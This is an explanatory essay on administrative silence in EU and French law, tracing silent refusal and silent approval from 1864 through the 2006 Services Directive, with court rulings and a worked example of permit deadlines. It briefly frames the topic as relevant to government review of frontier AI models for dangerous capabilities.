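# When silence counts as approval: the EU Services Directive, France's 2013 reform and dangerous AI capabilities

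## What it means when an authority's silence counts as an answer

Administrative silence is a public authority's failure to answer an application within the legal time limit. European legal systems give this failure a legal effect. Under a rule of silent refusal, the application counts as rejected once the deadline has passed. Under a rule of silent approval, also called tacit authorisation or deemed approval, the applicant has the permit. Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma compare thirteen countries in *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law* (2020) and note that no legal system relies on only one of these rules.

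Suppose a woman in Latvia applies for a licence to work as a private detective. Latvian authorities normally have one month to decide, but the month passes without a reply. The law could give the silence no effect, which leaves her with neither a licence nor a refusal and able only to write again. It could treat the silence as a refusal, in which case she still may not work but can challenge the decision before a higher authority or a court. Or it could treat the silence as approval, in which case she may start work at once, even if nobody has read her application.

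In Latvia, an authority's silence on an application for this licence counts as approval. This is an exception, according to the Latvian answers in ACA-Europe's *The judge and inert administration. Administrative discretionary power* (2023), a questionnaire for a seminar of the EU's highest administrative courts. Silence in Latvia generally means refusal, but it means approval for about 20 services, including the registration of travel agents and of businesses that deal in precious metals. Ministries reviewed their services and asked whether silent approval would be against the public interest. They decided that it might be for education services, and excluded them.

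### Permission first or inspection later

An authority's silence can count as an answer only where the law requires prior authorisation, meaning that an activity may not begin until an authority has allowed it. The alternative is inspection after the fact, where the business opens first and the authority acts later if an inspector finds something wrong. Honest businesses then lose no time waiting for permission, but the inspector may arrive after the damage is done.

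EU law has turned this trade-off into a legal test for services. The Services Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive 2006/123/EC*, 2006) allows a member state to require prior authorisation only if the scheme does not discriminate against the provider, there is an overriding reason of public interest, such as public health or environmental protection, and no milder measure would be enough, in particular because a later inspection would come "too late to be genuinely effective". A licence that passes this test therefore exists, at least in theory, because someone has to check before the activity starts.

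### The clock

The review period is the time an authority has to examine an application. Under the directive, it must be reasonable, and applicants must be able to find out its length in advance. The authority may extend it once if the case is complex, and must give its reasons before the original period runs out. *Silence is Golden?* (de Graaf and Hoogstra, 2013) found general periods of two months in France, eight weeks in the Netherlands and three months in Germany. Special laws lengthen or shorten these periods.

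When the period starts matters as much as how long it is. Under the directive, it starts only once the application is complete, with every required document. An authority that is short of time can therefore delay the deadline by saying that another document is missing. But if the period started on the day the file arrived, an applicant could submit an incomplete file and hope that nobody noticed before the deadline.

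At the time of de Graaf and Hoogstra's study, if silence meant refusal under French law, the time limit started on receipt, even if the file was incomplete and had gone to the wrong office. If silence meant approval, it started only once the competent authority had a complete file. The Dutch legislature preferred to start the time limit on receipt in every case and pause it while the authority waits for missing documents, because it thought a running time limit would give officials a reason to ask for them. The directive gives no guidance on when a file is complete, and de Graaf and Hoogstra reported that both France and Germany were having some difficulty with this question.

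An applicant also has to know which rule applies, so the directive requires the authority to acknowledge every application. The acknowledgement must state the review period, the available means of redress and, where applicable, that silence will mean approval.

Some duties to act have no fixed period, so nothing may happen when an authority stays silent. French courts then ask whether the authority has acted within a reasonable time. The French questionnaire answers in ACA-Europe's *Le juge et l'administration inerte. Le pouvoir discrétionnaire administratif* (2023) describe how judges weigh all the circumstances, and give passports and visas for refugees' families as examples. A court can order the authority to act by a certain date, with a financial penalty if it does not, and the applicant can claim damages. But the applicant cannot know beforehand what a judge will consider reasonable.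 A fixed period removes that uncertainty, but the law then has to settle what happens when the period ends.

### What silent refusal is for

A rule that treats silence as refusal protects applicants, even though it rejects their applications unread, because it gives them a decision to challenge. Courts that supervise the administration generally review decisions, so a person who has received none has nothing to bring before them. In France, the applicant has two months after the silent refusal to go to court and needs to prove only the date on which the authority received the request. If the judge finds the refusal unlawful, the judge can annul it and order the authority to decide again by a set date. Latvian courts can go further. Where only one decision would be correct, the court specifies its content, and the judgment takes the decision's place until the authority issues it.

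Silent refusal also protects the public. De Graaf and Hoogstra point out that the authority's silence does no harm to the interest for which the legislature created the licence, or to neighbours and competitors whom the activity might affect. The burden falls on the applicant. A would-be detective with a silent refusal has lost a month's income and now has to find a lawyer. For a modest permit, many people will presumably not bother, and the authority loses little by leaving the application undecided.

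### What silent approval is for

Silent approval changes who loses when an authority fails to answer, because the applicant acquires a right on the day the review period ends. In France the holder needs no further document, though the authority must issue a certificate on request. In Italy an architect may start work if the administration has not answered the application in time, according to an undated European Commission document. The EU made silent approval the default for permits to provide services in 2006, and France made it the default for most individual requests to its administration in 2013.

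Silent approval is meant partly to spare applicants the wait and partly to change how officials behave. According to the French account in ACA-Europe, the reformers of 2013 expected the risk of unlawful tacit decisions to act as a goad (*aiguillon*) on the administration. An authority that misses its deadline under silent refusal has at worst a lawsuit to defend, whereas under silent approval it has granted a permit it might have wanted to refuse.

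When silence counts as approval, the consequences of delay shift from the applicant to the authority and the public. The authority must find enough staff to decide in time or deal with approvals that nobody examined. The public bears the risks that the permit requirement was meant to catch. De Graaf and Hoogstra's central objection is that a tacit permit favours the applicant without any consideration of the public interest, which was the reason for requiring a licence. In practice, silent approval turns prior authorisation back into after-the-fact inspection for every application the authority does not decide in time.

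An authority can still cancel, or "withdraw", an approval that arose from its silence. In France, it can generally do so on its own initiative only if the approval was unlawful and only within four months. Third parties can also challenge the approval in court, but they have no written decision to read. French law therefore requires the administration to publish some applications in advance, with the date on which they will be approved if the authority stays silent.

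Whether a deadline with consequences speeds up a decision depends on why the authority is late. If an official has neglected a file, the deadline may well prompt a decision. But according to the French answers, delays come mostly from a growing number of requests and too few people to handle them, especially in immigration, planning and social assistance. The Latvian answers to ACA-Europe also mention a lack of staff, along with poor organisation. A deadline does not supply trained examiners or the money to pay them. It may lead an authority to move staff from one queue to another, or to refuse a request on the last day for fear of approving something by accident. Such a refusal would leave an applicant with a harmless request no better off.

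### Two errors

Every permit system can err by allowing a harmful activity or by delaying a harmless one. More careful review, with enough people to do it, reduces both errors. A rule about silence applies when nobody has finished the review, so it can only determine which error the system risks.

If an authority left ten applications unanswered, nine from people who deserve a permit and one from somebody who does not, silent refusal would keep all ten applicants waiting, while silent approval would let them all begin. The nine-to-one ratio may justify silent approval for detectives or travel agents, since an authority that learns of a bad one can usually still do something about it. But the ratio doesn't measure how much harm the tenth applicant can do, or whether anyone can undo it afterwards.

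France requires authorisation for research on human subjects, and silence after the indicative 45-day review period does not count as approval. Withdrawing a permit later would not undo an injury to a participant. A federation of beauty companies challenged a decree on such research, but in February 2017 an urgent-applications judge found no breach of the Services Directive, because protecting participants was an overriding reason of public interest and the scheme was proportionate to it.

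De Graaf and Hoogstra conclude that silent approval is useful only for simple procedures in which no third parties have a stake and the public interest suffers little or not at all. Governments that adopted the rule have mostly applied it more widely and then made exceptions.

### Who makes and interprets these rules

A directive is an EU law that obliges each member state to reach a certain result but lets it choose the legal form. States transpose a directive by passing or changing their own laws before a deadline. *All's Well That Bends Well* (2010) recounts that the 27 member states at the time had until 28 December 2009 to transpose the Services Directive, about three years after its adoption. Dutch law applied silent approval to all authorisation schemes within the directive's scope without further regulation, while German law applied it only where a specific act referred to it. National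 law is decisive because, in de Graaf and Hoogstra's opinion, the directive's article on silence is not precise and unconditional enough to have direct effect, so an applicant could not simply rely on it in court against a state that had failed to transpose it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union gives the binding interpretation of EU law, often in reply to a question from a national court. The idea of an overriding reason of public interest comes from its judgments on the freedom to set up a business and to provide services in another member state, and later judgments may develop it further. By the time of the 2023 seminar, no French court had asked the Court of Justice about administrative silence.

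Foreign readers can easily confuse France's Constitutional Council with its Conseil d'État. The Constitutional Council checks whether statutes respect the constitution. France's current bar on silent approval where it would endanger constitutional principles or public order draws on one of the Council's decisions, from January 1995. The Conseil d'État is the highest administrative court, so a dispute over a permit may end there, and one of its judges issued the 2017 ruling on medical research. It also advises the government on draft laws and on decrees, which are rules the government issues without a vote in parliament. The government must consult the Conseil d'État on decrees that exempt procedures from silent approval, and it may later have to judge whether those decrees are lawful.

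### Why the question has reached AI

In June 2026 a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework covering frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) with advanced cyber abilities. Developers would give the US government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier plan had proposed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but by September Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If testers with such a power run out of time while checking a model for dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons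 or large cyberattacks, the law will need to settle whether their silence counts as approval.

European and French experience can help with part of that answer. Legislators there had to go through thousands of ordinary decisions and choose which to exempt from approval by silence. Their reasons are on record, as is some of what happened to applicants and authorities afterwards. This record cannot show how long a competent test of an AI model takes or how likely a given model is to be dangerous. The exemptions are also imperfect evidence about risk, because French law allows them for good administration as well as for safety, and a procedure may be exempt only because the office in charge could not have met the deadline.

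## 1864 to 2001: silence as refusal in France, and the courts' first limits on silent approval

### Why silence became a refusal

In nineteenth-century France, anyone who wanted the Conseil d'État to annul an administrative act had to show it a decision. An official could therefore avoid a lawsuit by not answering. The jurist Édouard Laferrière described this problem in a treatise from the end of the century, part of which is online as the Revue générale du droit's *Conditions de recevabilité du recours pour excès de pouvoir* (2020).

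Laferrière did not think judges could solve the problem of official silence on their own. Someone suing over inaction can only ask a court to declare that an authority must act, and how. In his view, this would have judges running the administration without answering for the results. But he knew silence could deprive people of something they had a right to. A minister might ignore a claim for a retirement pension. A prefect, who represents the state in a French department, might never tell a landowner where the building line ran, so the owner could not start building beside the road. Laferrière called this a kind of denial of justice. The only solution he saw was for legislation to treat silence as a rejection, by a legal fiction, so that the applicant could challenge it like a real decision.

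The decree of 2 November 1864 did this for one kind of case. Article 7 gave ministers four months to rule on appeals against the decisions of subordinate authorities. If the minister had not ruled by then, the parties could consider their complaint rejected and go to the Conseil d'État. Election law had contained a similar rule since 1855, under which a protest against a municipal election counted as rejected if the local prefecture council had not ruled on it within a month.

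Few people could use the decree. It did not help those who asked a minister directly for a pension or the payment of a debt, and it did not cover the silence of prefects, mayors or local councils. In March 1869 the Conseil d'État ruled that no law or regulation let a man named Hervé appeal directly against his prefect's failure to answer a request to carry out works.

Under the same ruling, an applicant could complain to the minister about the prefect's silence, and if the minister also stayed silent for four months, the Conseil d'État would treat the two silences as a refusal. Laferrière was sceptical of this in his treatise, because the decree covered appeals against decisions, which the prefect had not made, and did not fix how long a prefect had to stay silent before anyone could complain. He explained the ruling, and a similar one a few years earlier, as an attempt to do justice against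 one large administration that had been systematically using silence to disguise its refusals and stay out of court.

Laferrière wanted parliament to extend the rule that silence meant refusal to every authority with its own power of decision, but only where the law obliged that authority to decide. In 1894 a parliamentary committee proposed a four-month limit for ministers' decisions in general. Laferrière objected that this would encourage reckless lawsuits over requests that rested on no right, and that it left out prefects and mayors, whose silence about building lines was the abuse that had come up most often.

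Parliament extended the rule in 1900. The senators Portelli and Sueur (2015), in *Bilan d'application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013*, date the law to 7 July, but the Conseil d'État's judgments cite it as the law of 17 July. The law, as quoted in Deguergue's (2015) *Le silence de l'Administration en droit administratif français*, applied to all disputes that could reach the Conseil d'État only as a challenge to an administrative decision. If more than four months passed without a decision, the parties could treat their request as rejected and sue. The law abolished what the jurist Maurice Hauriou called the administration's "privilege of silence", though the word "silence" entered the general rule only in 1956.

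The Conseil d'État's *Sieur X* (1911) shows what the law of 1900 changed. A man had asked the minister responsible for the postal service for compensation over an incident at a post office in the rue des Filles-du-Calvaire, and more than four months later he had no answer. The decree of 1864 would not have helped him, because it applied to appeals to a minister against a subordinate's decision, and he had made his claim directly to the minister. Under the law of 1900 he could ask the Conseil d'État to annul the "implicit decision of rejection", and the judges examined the facts of his claim.

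The law required authorities to give each complainant a receipt, which the complainant had to produce in court to prove when the four months had begun. Authorities soon saw that they might keep the period from ever starting by withholding the receipt. According to Deguergue, the Conseil d'État began to accept other proof in 1905. In 1920 it explained that the difficulty parliament had set out to remedy would fully remain if an administration could prevent the period from starting in this way. Complainants could instead use a bailiff's report, a minister's admission or a slip for a registered letter, as long as it proved the date.

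One objection to silent refusal is that it leaves files unread. Monot-Fouletier (2015), in *Le silence de l'administration française*, thinks this objection lost much of its force after a law of 8 February 1995 allowed administrative judges to order an authority to reconsider a file by a set date. Laferrière had thought judges should not have this power. For most of the twentieth century, an applicant could win against a silent refusal and still depend on the same office to take up the file again.

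### Several hundred exceptions

Silent approval spread in France after the Second World War. Desprairies, in *O silencio positivo no dereito francés*, attributes this to a wish to simplify and speed up procedures and to better respect applicants' rights.

By 2013 some 400 procedures worked this way, according to Portelli and Sueur, though a legal scholar whom Deguergue cites counted 500. Building permits were the best-known example. A century after Laferrière's landowner waited in vain for a building line, an owner who heard nothing about a permit application could, with some exceptions, start to build.

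Silent approval applied in fields that Monot-Fouletier calls sensitive, such as dismissing employees, opening private health facilities and demolishing buildings. The exceptions had accumulated across tax, social, planning and rural law, each with its own legal basis. The list is not evidence that anyone had compared 400 activities and found them safe enough to approve by default.

France's two highest public-law bodies also disagreed about who could add to the list. In 1969 the Constitutional Council held that silence as refusal was a general principle of law, from which only a statute could depart. In 1970 the Conseil d'État held that it was a rule of procedure, which the government could set aside by decree, without a vote in parliament. Monot-Fouletier suggests that the Conseil d'État was reluctant to call it a general principle because such principles normally protect citizens, whereas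 this rule meant that their requests were refused. The Conseil d'État accepted the Constitutional Council's view only in February 2001, and by then parliament had expressly allowed the government to create exceptions by decree.

### Security cameras and the Constitutional Council

The first constitutional limit on silent approval came from a law about security cameras. The Sénat's *Projet de loi d'orientation et de programmation relatif à la sécurité* (1994), which the upper house adopted on 10 November 1994, let public authorities film streets and allowed cameras to cover places open to the public that faced a particular risk of assault or theft. Each system needed a permit from the prefect. Except in defence matters, a departmental commission chaired by a judge or retired judge had to give its opinion first.

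If the prefect did not reply within four months, the applicant received the permit. Owners of existing cameras had to file a declaration, which counted as an application. Prefects would presumably have received many files in the first few months, each with the same four-month deadline.

In late December, members of both chambers referred the law to the Constitutional Council. They argued that cameras threatened individual liberty, freedom of movement and privacy, and that parliament had not provided enough safeguards. The Council's summary of their complaints does not mention the four-month clause, so the Council may have raised that point itself.

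In decision 94-352 DC of 18 January 1995, the Conseil constitutionnel, as the Council is called in French, accepted most of the camera scheme. Public order is a constitutional objective too, and parliament could pursue it by letting prefects authorise cameras, provided that the law protected individual liberties. The Council then went through the safeguards one by one:

- Operators had to tell the public about the cameras and could not film the inside of buildings or, specifically, their entrances.
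- The commission that advised the prefect had to be independent.
- The prefect's permit had to lay down precautions, in particular about who would run the system or watch the images.
- People could ask to see recordings of themselves, and could take any difficulty to the commission or to a court.
- Operators had to destroy recordings within a month unless a criminal investigation needed them.
- Anyone who recorded without a permit or misused the images faced criminal penalties.

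The Constitutional Council struck out the four-month clause and left the rest of the camera article in place, subject to its reading of certain terms. It agreed that parliament may depart from the general principle that silence means rejection. But because cameras can endanger individual liberty, it held that parliament could not make permission to install them depend on how diligently the administrative authority acted. That would deprive constitutional principles of their legal guarantees.

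The Council gave this reasoning in a single paragraph and did not explain which guarantees would disappear. Some clearly depend on the prefect's answer, because a permit granted by silence cannot include precautions about who watches the screens and may be granted before the commission has given its opinion. Other safeguards would have remained, including the notices to the public, the one-month limit on recordings and the criminal penalties. These mostly apply once a camera is running, and the Council evidently did not think they made up for the lack of a prior examination.

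Protecting liberty can also mean ruling out checks in advance. Desprairies recalls that in 1971 the Constitutional Council struck down a bill under which a court would have checked an association's legality before the association acquired legal capacity. The Council held that freedom of association rules out any such prior intervention. In that case, the check threatened the liberty of the people filing the papers. With cameras, the permit protects the people the applicant wants to film, who have not applied for anything and may not know that an application exists.

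The Council's decision did not define how great a risk to liberty must be before silent approval becomes unconstitutional, and it cited no evidence about how often prefects missed deadlines or what harm unexamined cameras had done. The clause had never taken effect, so there was no experience with it. The ruling concerned a single sentence about cameras, and it would have stayed narrow if parliament had not taken it up five years later.

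### The law of 12 April 2000

A statute of 12 April 2000, on citizens' rights in their dealings with the administration, set rules for both silent refusal and silent approval. Article 21 kept refusal as the general rule and cut the period of silence from four months to two. The government could set a different period by decree if a procedure was urgent or complex. Article 22 made two months of silence count as approval in cases listed by decrees on which the Conseil d'État had given its advice.

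Article 22 also restricted those decrees. Deguergue reproduces the original wording, which ruled out silent approval where it would conflict with France's international commitments, public order, the protection of liberties or other constitutional principles. Monot-Fouletier traces the inclusion of liberties to the 1995 decision. The government now had to consider them before adding any procedure to the list, not only those involving cameras.

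The new limit was also broader than the Council's reasoning, which had rested on individual liberty. Public order could cover other dangers, such as those from weapons. International commitments could include EU directives, several of which the Court of Justice was about to interpret as limiting silent approval. France's present exceptions repeat these limits. In 2000, however, Article 22 restricted only the government. Parliament could still introduce silent approval by statute, subject only to the constitution and France's European and international obligations.

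An exchange in parliament shows how the limit worked and how it affected applicants. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 4470*, from October 2002, the deputy Jacques Myard complained that prefectures were taking extremely long to process applications for security cameras, and that many establishments affected by crime could not get protection. He asked the interior minister to consider treating silence as approval after a reasonable period.

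The ministry refused in January 2003. Relying on Article 22 and the 1995 decision, it concluded that neither a decree nor a statute could introduce silent approval for cameras, because someone had to verify the legal safeguards before a camera was installed. A decree of May 2002 had lengthened the period for cameras to four months, because prefects had to consult the commission and often had to ask applicants to complete their files. Silence after four months meant refusal, but a prefect could still approve the application later.

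The ministry's only response to the delays was to regularly instruct prefects to handle applications diligently. So the safeguard against approving cameras without examination had not made examinations quicker. A shopkeeper who had suffered several thefts could go to court after four months, but Myard had asked for a faster solution.

### Belgium's silent environmental permits

The Court of Justice of the European Communities set its own limit in *Commission v Belgium* (2001), a case about waste, industrial fumes and discharges into water. The judgment describes how some of the rules in Flanders and Wallonia treated silence on an application for an environmental permit. If the first authority did not decide, the application counted as refused. But if the competent authority at the second level did not decide in time, the permit counted as granted. A company could therefore get permission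 to pollute without an answer from either authority.

The European Commission, which brings cases against member states that do not carry out EU law, argued that this conflicted with five directives. Four of them required prior authorisation: Directive 75/442 on waste, Directive 76/464 on dangerous substances in water, Directive 80/68 on groundwater and Directive 84/360 on air pollution from industrial plants. The fifth, Directive 85/337, required the environmental effects of certain projects to be assessed before an authority consented to them.

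The Commission had asked Belgium for its observations in July 1998. Belgium's reply, which arrived in January 1999, included a defence by the Flemish government. The Flemish authorities wrote that silent authorisation had a limited scope and that they had issued only a small number of such permits. They said that officials and advisory bodies knew what would happen if they missed the deadline, so they examined every application thoroughly. In a further letter, received in March 1999, the Flemish government added that a silent permit did not imply passivity or neglect, because each request led to a detailed assessment.

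This was the incentive argument for silent approval, with the further claim that somebody had read even the files that received no decision. The judgment contains no figures to test that claim. Even if it was true, it is hard to see why the authority needed silent approval, since an official who has examined a file in detail can usually sign a decision. A neighbour of the plant also cannot tell whether the authority stayed silent because it had found nothing wrong or because nobody had opened the file.

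By the time the case reached the Court of Justice, Belgium no longer disputed the failure and pointed to new legislation that the regions were preparing. The judges therefore never answered the Flemish argument directly, but their interpretation of the directives ruled it out.

The Commission cited *Commission v Italy* (C-360/87), a 1991 judgment in which the Court had found silent authorisation incompatible with the groundwater directive, and asked the judges to apply the same reasoning to the other four directives. The judges quoted *Commission v Germany* (C-131/88), also from 1991, which held that the groundwater directive requires an authority to adopt "an express measure, either prohibition or authorisation" after each investigation and in the light of its results. For the directive on environmental assessment, they relied on *Linster*, a 2000 judgment in which the Court had described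 the directive's essential aim as assessing a project's effects before anyone consents to it.

On 14 June 2001 the Court concluded from these cases that silent authorisation could not be compatible with any of the five directives. Where a directive requires prior authorisation, or an assessment before authorisation, national authorities must "examine individually every request". Belgian law allowed permits to be granted without that examination, regardless of how often this happened or how conscientious Flemish officials were. The regions' draft legislation did not help Belgium's case because the deadlines for implementing the directives had already passed.

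EUWID's *ECJ rules against tacit grant of authorisations*, a trade report for the waste industry, stated that a system of silent approvals or silent rejections was incompatible with the waste directive. That is broader than the Court's conclusion, which mentions only silent authorisation, although the Court described both parts of the Belgian system.

The Court did not rule against silent refusal in 2001, but the mistake is understandable. The sentence from the German case calls for an express measure whether the answer is yes or no, and an authority that refuses an application by staying silent has not examined it individually either. Someone could use those passages to argue against silent refusal in a later case.

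A year after the judgment, Belgium had still not told the Commission of any corrective measures, according to WaterWorld's *Commission warns Belgium, Sweden and Finland about non-compliance with environmental laws* (2002). In July 2002 the Commission opened the treaty procedure for states that do not carry out a judgment. It explained that EU law requires an administration to do more than remain passive, and that citizens can expect "proper and express consideration" of activities that may affect them or their environment. In July 2003, more than two years after the judgment, the Commission formally demanded that Belgium comply fully, according to Agence Europe's *Commission sends Belgium reasoned opinion for non-respect of Court ruling* (2003).

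### Liberty at risk and the duty to examine

The Constitutional Council and the Court of Justice both refused to let protection depend on officials' diligence. The Council stated this in its decision, and the Court rejected the Flemish defence because it relied on diligence alone. Their reasoning otherwise differs, which affects how far each limit reaches.

The Constitutional Council accepted that parliament may let silence count as approval, except where the activity endangers a constitutional liberty. This lets a government go on approving harmless minor requests by default, but someone has to judge the danger of each activity. The Council supplied no scale for that judgment. It treated a camera outside a bank and a camera trained on a public square alike because both belonged to the same permit scheme, although they do not threaten liberty equally.

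The Court of Justice asked whether the directive required an authority to authorise or assess a project before it went ahead. If so, the authority had to do it, even for a small discharge that would almost certainly have been approved. The danger of the particular project did not matter, because the EU legislature had already weighed the danger when it chose to require a permit. This test is easier to apply than the Council's, and it leaves officials less room to argue that their own procedure is an exception.

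The Court was interpreting five environmental directives, and its reasoning did not cover permits that existed only in national law. If a requirement of prior authorisation were enough on its own to rule out silent approval, France's silent building permits would also have been unlawful, along with every other silent permit in Europe.

The two approaches also differ, at least in principle, when an authority examines an application but does not reply. Suppose a prefect's staff had studied a camera application, found it harmless and let the four months run out. The Council's concern for liberty would be weaker in that case, but its objection to the clause would stand, because the law did not guarantee that anyone had studied the file. Under the sentence that the Court took from the German groundwater case, the authority must both study the application and adopt an express measure in the light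 of what it found.

Both courts were deciding what a legal guarantee requires, and neither relied on evidence that silent permits had caused harm. There was no record of cameras that prefects had approved by silence under the disputed clause, and the Belgian judgment does not mention any polluted river. The rulings therefore don't show how often an unexamined permit turns out badly. Neither court set a deadline for the examination it required, so an authority could comply with both rulings and still keep an applicant waiting.

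The two limits also differed in how they could be changed. Parliament cannot override the Constitutional Council with an ordinary statute, as the interior ministry acknowledged when it turned Myard down. The Court of Justice was enforcing a duty set by directives, which the EU legislature can amend. The legislature could also write a new directive giving silence the opposite effect for other kinds of permit, as it did for services in 2006.

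## 2004 to 2009: the EU Services Directive makes silence approval by default

### Slow permits as a barrier to trade

EU law gives a business from one member state the right to set up in another. But the business still needs any permits the second state requires, and if the responsible office takes a year to answer, it can make little use of that right while it waits.

The Services Directive, in full *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), opens with 118 recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the directive's articles. In recital 43, the legislators named the "complexity, length and legal uncertainty" of administrative procedures as a fundamental difficulty for service businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones. They complained of duplicate procedures,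 arbitrary officials, and waits that were too long or had no fixed end. These problems deterred businesses most strongly from expanding into other member states.

Under Recital 43, states should require a permit only where one is essential, and where they do, silence should count as approval after a certain time. These remedies became Article 9 and Article 13(4). The recital has no figures on how long permits took or how often authorities failed to answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem was silence and how much was slow or needlessly complicated decisions.

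The legislators chose a general law because they thought it would be extremely complicated for the European Commission to take states to court over one barrier at a time, especially after the EU's enlargement. *All's Well That Bends Well* describes the result as unusual, since EU laws on services normally set common standards for a particular trade. Nobody could write detailed standards for services in general, so the directive limits what national laws may demand. It therefore sets the rule for unanswered applications but leaves national law to determine who deserves a permit.

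### Parliament votes to delete the rule

The Commission adopted its proposal on 13 January 2004. The proposal drew mass protests, largely over the "country of origin principle", under which a business working temporarily in another member state would have had to follow only its home state's laws. The final directive does not contain that principle.

The European Parliament also voted against silent approval, adopting two amendments at its first reading in February 2006 to delete it from the proposal. The European Commission rejected both in its *Amended proposal for a Directive* (2006), dated 4 April, because it considered the rule "key to facilitating the freedom of establishment". But it added a recital, in line with discussions among national governments in the Council, clarifying that states could make different arrangements for certain activities if overriding reasons of public interest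 objectively justified them.

The European Parliament (2006) approved the Council's version of the directive, with amendments, at its second reading on 15 November. The directive became law on 12 December and still included silent approval. The final wording also includes "a legitimate interest of third parties" among the possible reasons for an exception, which the Commission had not mentioned when it described its new recital in April.

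In April the Commission also objected to Parliament's proposal to free authorities from giving reasons when they granted a permit, arguing that this could make it virtually impossible for third parties to challenge the permit in court. This objection is hard to reconcile with the Commission's defence of silent approval, because a permit that arises from silence has no reasons either, and a neighbour who wants to contest it faces the same difficulty. Parliament's exemption survived in Article 10(6) of the adopted text, which requires an authority to give full reasons for every decision except a decision to grant the permit.

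### When a state may require a permit

Articles 9 to 13 apply when a business sets up in a member state, including its own. Under Article 9, a state may require a permit only if, among other conditions, a later inspection would come too late.

A government cannot avoid this test by calling its permit something else. The European Commission's 2007 *Handbook on implementation of the Services Directive* gives the example of a business that files a declaration and may start only if the authority has not reacted within a set period. This counts as an authorisation scheme because the business has to wait for a decision, even if only an implied one. The Commission told governments that in many situations they could replace a permit with monitoring or with a declaration that lets the business start at once, which is not an authorisation scheme.

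Under Recital 54, states should require permits only where an inspector could not find a service's defects afterwards, taking into account the dangers that could arise without a prior check. Some defects may stay hidden from a later inspection, such as those inside a wall that builders have closed up. Others are easy to find but may hurt someone before the inspector arrives, such as a loose bolt on a fairground ride.

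The Court of Justice applied Article 9 to holiday flats in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2020) of 22 September. Two owners, including the company Cali Apartments, had repeatedly let studios in France for short periods through Airbnb without a local permit. French law required a permit in certain municipalities to deal with a shortage of affordable long-term rental housing. The Court ruled that such a requirement was compatible with the directive, as Agence Europe reported. A permit requirement can therefore satisfy Article 9 even if the activity puts nobody in physical danger. One holiday flat does little harm, but many tenants may have had to look for a home elsewhere by the time inspectors have found and prosecuted several thousand cases.

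Article 13(4) seems odd beside Article 9. After silent approval, the only check left is a later inspection, and the premise of Article 9 is that a later inspection would come too late. Taken literally, the argument for requiring a permit would nearly always be an argument for exempting it from silent approval. The legislators can't have meant that, because their default would then have applied to almost nothing.

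The European Commission argued in its handbook that silent approval leaves authorities enough time, because each state should base the review period on how long an examination takes, and the period starts only once the authority has every document. On this view, silent approval should be rare and result from a failure that the authority could have avoided. This holds if an authority has enough staff for the applications it receives. But a period long enough to examine one file may be too short if two hundred arrive in the same month, and the directive has no separate rule for that.

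### A worked example: 1 March to 18 June

Suppose a woman wants to open a climbing hall, and national law requires a permit with a hypothetical review period of 60 days. Article 13(3), as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, lets each state set the length of this period. According to the handbook, a reasonable length depends on how complex the procedure is, so a state may set different periods for different permits.

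She files her application on 1 March through a point of single contact, an office or website where a business can complete all its paperwork. The authority sends her an acknowledgement under Article 13(5), telling her that she will have the permit if she hears nothing within 60 days. Parliament had wanted authorities to send acknowledgements only on request. The Commission refused because this would have created more work for applicants and made it harder for courts to review the authority's actions.

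Her proof of insurance is missing. Under Article 13(6), the authority must tell her this as quickly as possible and explain how it affects the review period. She sends the document on 20 March, and the 60 days begin then. If she sends it through the point of single contact, the period starts on the day the contact point has everything, according to the handbook, so she loses no time if the contact point takes a week to forward the file.

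Sixty days from 20 March is 19 May. If the period had started when she first applied, it would have ended on 30 April, so the missing document delayed the deadline by 19 days.

In the middle of May, an official finds the plans for the climbing walls unusually complicated. The authority can extend the deadline once if it notifies the applicant of the new deadline and the reasons by the end of 19 May. The directive allows an extension only "for a limited time" but sets no maximum, and the handbook describes extensions as a measure for exceptional cases. The authority extends the deadline by 30 days, to 18 June.

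The authority doesn't answer by the deadline on 18 June, so the permit counts as granted under Article 13(4) and she can open the hall. She has waited 109 days under a rule with a 60-day time limit, even though the authority has missed only one deadline.

Small changes to this story would alter the result:

- If the letter extending the period had reached her on 20 May, it would have been too late, because she would already have had the permit.
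- If the authority had refused the application on 18 June, it would have needed to give full reasons, and she could have gone to court. The Commission warned in its handbook that standard phrases do not count as reasons.
- If the authority had written on 18 June only to say that it was still considering the plans, the answer would be less certain. Article 13(4) requires a "response", not a decision. But if a holding letter were enough, an authority could send one every month, and the limit of one extension would mean nothing.
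- If the authority had noticed another missing document on 10 June, it might have argued that the 60 days had never begun. Its duty to report missing documents as quickly as possible counts against this, but Article 13 does not lay down what follows if it breaks that duty.

Under Article 11, the permit she gets through silence has no time limit as a rule. It normally also covers the whole country, although a state can usually require a separate permit for each set of premises, so she may need another if she opens a second hall.

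Nobody has checked whether she meets the conditions for the permit. Under Article 10(5), authorities grant permits after "an appropriate examination", but here there may have been none. Article 11(4) lets states revoke a permit when its holder no longer meets the conditions, but a holder whom nobody examined may never have met them. Parliament had proposed broader wording, under which no longer meeting the conditions was the main case for revocation but not the only one, and the Commission narrowed it. Articles 9 to 13 contain no express rule for a permit that was wrong from the start, so national law on withdrawal has to cover such permits.

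### Fields outside the directive

Many of the activities in which a mistake would do most harm are not subject to Article 13 at all. Article 2 takes whole fields out of the directive. The Commission's 2004 proposal already excluded finance, electronic communications and transport, and Parliament added most of the others in 2006. The recitals give reasons for some of them:

| Field outside the directive | Who proposed leaving it out | Reason |
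|---|---|---|
| Banking, insurance and other financial services | Commission | The EU has separate laws for them |
| Electronic communications | Commission | EU laws of 2002 had already removed most individual permits |
| Transport, including taxis, ambulances and ports | Commission | None in the recital |
| Healthcare | Parliament | None in the recital, but the Commission promised a separate initiative |
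| Gambling | Parliament | Its "specific nature", which involves public policy and consumer protection |
| Social housing, childcare and support for people in need | Parliament | Human dignity and social solidarity |
| Film, television and radio | Parliament | None in the recital |
| Taxation | Parliament, which made the exclusion complete | The EU treaty has separate rules for tax |

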